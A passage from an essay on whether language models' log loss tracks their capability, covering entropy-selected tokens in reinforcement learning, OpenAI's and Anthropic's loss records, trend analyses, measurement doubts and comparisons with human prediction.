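| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | from 8% to over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | from 45% to about 8% |

Changing a few dozen to a few hundred tokens was therefore enough to add or remove everything the model had gained from reinforcement learning. The base model's replacement tokens usually made sense in context, and some meant the same as the tokens they replaced, yet the solutions that followed went wrong more often. At the positions where the two models differed, the trained model's top-ranked token was already among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time.

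The two models share almost all their knowledge, so this experiment measures only what reinforcement learning added. It doesn't show that a base model's competence depends on 4% or 10% of its tokens. The base model still had to do the algebra between the tokens where the models' predictions differed, and a model that couldn't do algebra would gain little from having "suppose" inserted in the right places. *Sparse but Critical* also found that training a model to imitate written solutions changes its predictions at far more positions than reinforcement learning does. Chat models of Llama 2's generation learned partly by imitation, so newer reasoning models may have lost less of their ability to predict ordinary text than Li and colleagues' results suggest. Neither study measured this.

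### Which tokens are the forks?

Later researchers mostly accept that a minority of tokens drives reinforcement learning, but several doubt that entropy is the right way to find them. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most phrases that plan a solution have high entropy, but less than 10% of high-entropy tokens belong to such phrases. The rest mainly reflect different ways of phrasing the same thing. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy are mostly mathematical terms and line breaks, while words like "wait" and "perhaps" are more common among the tokens the model gave the lowest probability.

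*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model whose probability is split between "company" and "company's". The entropy is high, but the solution will proceed the same way with either token. The paper proposes substituting other tokens at a position, letting the model finish the solution several times from each, and checking how much the results change. This is a better definition of an important token than high entropy, but it takes far more computation.

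Entropy is still a fairly good guide to where training changes a model. In a small test on 2,048 tokens of mathematics, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 70% of the change. But *Sparse but Critical* found that DAPO also changed some predictions the base model had been confident about, and training restricted to high-entropy tokens would miss these.

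The closest thing to a failed replication is *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which selected tokens by a different measure, how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text. Training on the selected tokens alone worked in some runs, but in others the answers became far too short or the reasoning became unstable. The researchers preferred to keep all the tokens and weight them differently. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) also replaces the strict cutoff with graded weights, and *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) selects tokens by combining entropy with probability. The exact figure of 20% is therefore best seen as a setting that worked for certain Qwen models.

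### Few tokens can still make up much of the loss

Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that these forks contribute much of the log loss, although forks are sometimes cited as evidence that ability rests on a part of the text that hardly affects it. When a model samples text from its own predictions, its expected loss on each token equals its entropy there. If every token in the top fifth by entropy had an entropy of exactly 0.672 nats, and all the others had the highest entropy the published figures allow, the top fifth would still account for about 40% of the model's loss on its own reasoning. The true share must be higher. Forks therefore differ from tokens that depend on distant text, which are also rare but add little to the average loss.

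The share could be different on text by other writers. Much of the loss at a fork is also entropy, because a model can't know whether an author will write "however" or "but". Reinforcement learning teaches the model which choice leads to a correct answer, and the model can learn this without predicting authors any better. The tokens that matter for reinforcement learning may therefore differ from those a base model's competence depends on. Nobody seems to have run the corresponding experiment on pretraining, which would look for the tokens of ordinary web text whose loss best predicts general ability.

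None of these experiments tested people. Fang and colleagues' method could be adapted to do so by sorting the tokens in Redwood's guessing game by how much a strong model's predictions improve when it sees more than the last few words. If the surface-statistics explanation is right, people should be furthest behind small models on tokens that can be predicted from the last few words, and closest to them, or even ahead, on tokens that depend on earlier sentences. The newspaper tests from the 1990s suggest such a pattern, since people caught up with predictions based on word counts only when they had more context.

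## Loss and capability in the records of frontier models

Most models in the controlled experiments were small by 2026 standards. In November and December of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic published loss records for their frontier models, covering several years of rapid progress. OpenAI's record is the strongest evidence so far that log loss measures intelligence. Anthropic's reply lists models that became much more capable while their loss stayed the same.

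### OpenAI's case for loss

Pachocki argues that most other methods in AI only harness the intelligence of a trained predictor. If that's right, the most informative thing to track is how well each new base model predicts text it hasn't seen.

OpenAI tracks loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which it can keep out of the training data. Public benchmarks lack this advantage, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. A model trained on much of the internet has often seen the benchmark questions, or close variants of them, so a higher score may only mean that it has memorized the answers.

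*OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports a log loss of about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the model at 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

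| Model | Log loss in nats | Perplexity | Average probability of the true token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model with new mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| OpenAI's forecast range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

The average in the last column is a geometric mean, which equals 1 divided by the perplexity. A fall of 0.08 nats in loss multiplies this average by e^0.08, so GPT-4 gives the true token about 8% more probability on average than GPT-3.5 does. The fall of 0.23 nats from GPT-3.5 to the model with new mathematics raises the average by about 26%. These gains multiply from token to token, so over 1,000 tokens of code, a fall of 0.23 nats per token makes the whole text about 10^100 times as probable.

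The average loss doesn't show which tokens a model predicts better. Between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.15 nats. This could happen if the newer model gave every true token 16% more probability, perhaps because it better predicts how OpenAI's programmers name and space things. It could also happen if the model did no better on 49 tokens out of 50 but gave the fiftieth about 1,800 times more probability, because it can infer what the program must do next. Whether loss mostly measures surface statistics depends on which of these is closer to the truth.

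According to overfeed.news, OpenAI found that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, does not lower perplexity. If much of the loss came from tokens that depend on solving a problem, we might expect reasoning first to help. But the finding only weakly supports the surface-statistics explanation, because models learn to reason towards correct answers, not towards what a programmer will type next, and Li and colleagues found that post-training can make a model worse at predicting other people's text.

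### A slow fall and then a fast one

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of OpenAI's figures two days later. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The average probability of the true token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. At the faster rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months and to 0.68 in about six.

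The scaling law that Barnett used for forecasting predicts that loss will fall by less each year if a company multiplies its models' parameters and training data by the same factor every year. If loss falls faster than that, the company scaled up more quickly, found better training methods, or changed something that affects the measurement. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computation used in training, which would help distinguish the first two possibilities.

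The figure of 0.022 a year is an average over an uneven period. The loss fell by about 0.08 nats between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than that average implies for all of 2023 to 2025, and then hardly moved. thezvi points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Without GPT-3.5, the earlier line would probably be flatter and the acceleration would look even larger, so the factor of seven is only rough.

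### Doubts about the measurement

The flat stretch may be partly an effect of the new tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 nats per token instead of 0.91, because the same total loss would be divided among fewer tokens. GPT-4o's published loss is about 0.904. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, GPT-4o would in this example be about 0.05 nats per token better than GPT-4 when both are measured with the new tokenizer, but the chart would show almost no progress. Correcting the figures would make the fall in loss before 2026 steeper and the acceleration smaller. It would not affect comparisons between models that use the same tokenizer.

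The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a different concern. Because recent models train more on code, their better prediction of code might reflect the change in training mixture and exaggerate their improvement in everything else. Ivanov tested this on models with public weights and got much the same results with code, web text and a mixture of other material. This gives some reassurance about loss on code in general, although Ivanov couldn't test OpenAI's models or sample.

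Ord also suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out code is small. A small sample matters more when the difference in loss is small. If the gap between two models' losses had a standard deviation of 1 nat across 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error of the average gap would be 0.01 nats. That is too large to distinguish models whose losses are 0.904 and 0.902, but it hardly matters for a fall from 0.91 to 0.76. The uncertainty would be greater if the tokens came from a few similar files.

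Even an accurate loss isn't enough to tell which abilities a model has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whose reaction thezvi quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Researchers noticed the new mathematics first and linked it to the number 0.76 afterwards. OpenAI did forecast "transformative capabilities" in advance for the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but the phrase is too vague for a strict test.

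### Models that improved at the same loss

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan compared models' losses with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index of capability, to show how much capability reinforcement learning can add without changing the loss. The figures below are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

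| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a similar public scale that combines results from many benchmarks, helps show how large these differences are. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If a point means about the same on both scales, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is slightly larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

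The almost identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 suggest that the three have the same base model or very similar ones. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain in capability from GPT-4o to o3. This training taught o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, so part of the gain comes from the extra computation they use on each question.

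GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based partly on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) notes that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

The same table contains a comparison that supports Pachocki. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 reasons at length before answering, so their post-training was more alike. The model with the lower loss, by about 0.028 nats, is also more capable, by 10 points. If that rate held generally, reinforcement learning gave o3 as much as a further fall of about 0.06 nats would have, or nearly three years of progress on METR's earlier trend. Two models are far too few to establish a rate, but the calculation gives some idea of how much capability the loss figures don't capture.

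thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence in three that progress accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

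A single index may make some of this progress look broader than it is. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI may have missed a change. Still, loss may be a better guide to abilities that are hard to check than to those that reinforcement learning has targeted.

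Models continued to become more capable at a given loss into 2026. thezvi reads OpenAI's chart as putting GPT-5.5's base model at about the same loss on code as GPT-4.5's. GPT-4.5 scores 137 on Anthropic's index, while GPT-5.5 Pro, the version that uses more computation on each answer, scores 161.7 on Epoch AI's. Even allowing for the two different indexes, the gap is more than 20 points.

None of this contradicts Pachocki's view that the intelligence comes from pretraining. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. In that case, GPT-4o and o3 may have had much the same knowledge, and o3 could make better use of it. This fits the finding in *Sparse but Critical* that reinforcement learning mostly promotes tokens the base model already ranked near the top. But capability usually means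 what a model can do now, and a measure of what it could learn to do doesn't measure that.

### Comparisons across developers

OpenAI and Anthropic measured their models' losses on different private code, so those losses can't be used to check whether loss ranks models from different companies correctly. Public models allow that check because anyone can test them on the same text.

In an earlier study of base models, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared about 30 public models from many organizations. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recent text, which avoids most of the trouble with tokenizers, and compared this with the model's average score on 12 benchmarks. They matched the text to each kind of ability: web pages for knowledge and common sense, code for programming, and research papers for mathematics.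 Bits per character and average score had a nearly linear relationship, with a correlation of about −0.95. Du and colleagues, who had trained their own models on identical data, also checked two public families, LLaMA and Pythia, and again found that loss predicted test scores.

These studies tested base models, or models close to them, so they did not cover the large differences in post-training that separate GPT-4o from o3. To find out what happens when post-training differs that much, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with public weights. The sample included every such model that had both an ECI score and an available base model, except one that was too large for Ivanov's machine. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had from 8 billion to about a trillion parameters.

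For each model, Ivanov measured the base model's log loss on text newer than any of the models' training data, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. A linear regression then estimated the finished model's score:

ECI score = a + b × (log loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

The constant c is the number of points that models gain per year when their loss stays the same. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Loss and time together account for 90% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.90), but this doesn't mean that loss alone accounts for that much.

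The best open-weight reasoning models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year. Roughly half of that gain (6.9 points, or 52%, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in prediction, through better post-training, more computation per answer and anything else that changed over time. The rest coincided with lower loss.

Models released later tend to have lower loss, so the effects of loss and release date are hard to separate in a regression on 19 models, and the interval is wide as a result. Some of Ivanov's alternative analyses, such as one using only a single laboratory's models, changed the estimate more than others, but 52% was within the error bars of all of them. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

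Kaplan's examples suggest faster gains at fixed loss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 10 points more, or about 15 points a year. o3 came out eleven months after GPT-4o and scored 22 points more, or about 24 points a year. But Kaplan chose these cases to show what loss doesn't measure, and the gain from GPT-4o to o3 also includes the change from ordinary chat models to reasoning models. Ivanov's models were all reasoning models already.

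### Loss, benchmarks and shared vocabulary

A close relationship between loss and benchmark scores doesn't prove that loss measures understanding, since both might depend on something more superficial. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) examines one candidate, which is how much a benchmark's words resemble those of the training text.

Unigram loss measures how well word frequencies in the training text predict the words in a benchmark. It is the log loss on the benchmark's words when each word's probability is its share of the training text, regardless of context, so it is low when the benchmark mostly uses words that were common in training. In extensive pretraining experiments, models did better on a benchmark when the training text had a lower unigram loss on it. When the overall match was about equal, how frequently the words appeared also made a difference. Counting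 words takes no understanding of either text, so this is evidence that benchmark scores partly reflect familiarity with the material.

Unigram loss can't be the main explanation for the relationship between loss and capability, though. Two models trained on the same text have the same unigram loss on any benchmark, because it is calculated from the word counts in the training text. Yet in Du and colleagues' experiment, models trained on the same mixture differed greatly in their scores, and the differences followed their actual log loss. The unigram result concerns the choice of training text, and earlier experiments had already found that loss corresponds to ability least reliably when the training text varies.

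Familiarity can also help because it comes with knowledge of the subject. A model that has read a lot of chemistry will know the words in a chemistry exam and probably some chemistry too.

### Where people fit

The human results seem to contradict OpenAI's record only if a given log loss must indicate the same capability in every predictor. Among base models trained on broadly similar text, lower loss usually goes with higher capability, even across developers. Loss becomes an unreliable way to compare capability when the predictors have learned in different ways. GPT-4.5 and o3 differ in post-training, and people differ from both in almost everything about how they learned language.

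Two models aren't comparable just because they share a developer or a product name. The three Claude Sonnet models have consecutive version numbers, but you can't tell from their loss which is the most capable. Ivanov's 19 models vary widely in size, yet loss and date together predict their scores well. All 19 learned to predict text and then learned to reason through post-training, and this similarity seems to matter more than a shared developer or name.

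People are a far more extreme exception than any of Kaplan's models. In the paired-comparison experiment, their loss was higher than GPT-2 small's by roughly one bit per token (about 0.69 nats) or more. That is three times the fall in loss from GPT-3.5 to the model that produced new mathematics, though the ratio is only a rough guide because the texts differ and the human figure is very uncertain. A curve fitted to language models' loss and capability would place people below GPT-2 in capability.

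OpenAI's losses are also not directly comparable with human results because they are for base models, before post-training teaches them to do anything except predict. People can only be tested after years of learning to speak, work and get things right, so the closest machine equivalent would be the loss of the finished model. Li and colleagues found that this loss was higher than the base model's for chat models of 2023 and 2024. If the same is true of o3, the official figure of 0.902 makes o3 look like a better predictor than it now is. Measuring finished reasoning models on ordinary web text would show whether they have become more like people, with more capability and worse prediction. They would have to get much worse at prediction to do as badly as people do.

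OpenAI's record also doesn't show how much of the loss reflects reasoning. If the models' grasp of surface statistics and their reasoning improved together, the loss would rank the models correctly whatever share of it reflected reasoning. OpenAI could estimate that share by reporting the loss separately for different kinds of token, such as names, punctuation, and the lines of code that depend on what the rest of the program does.
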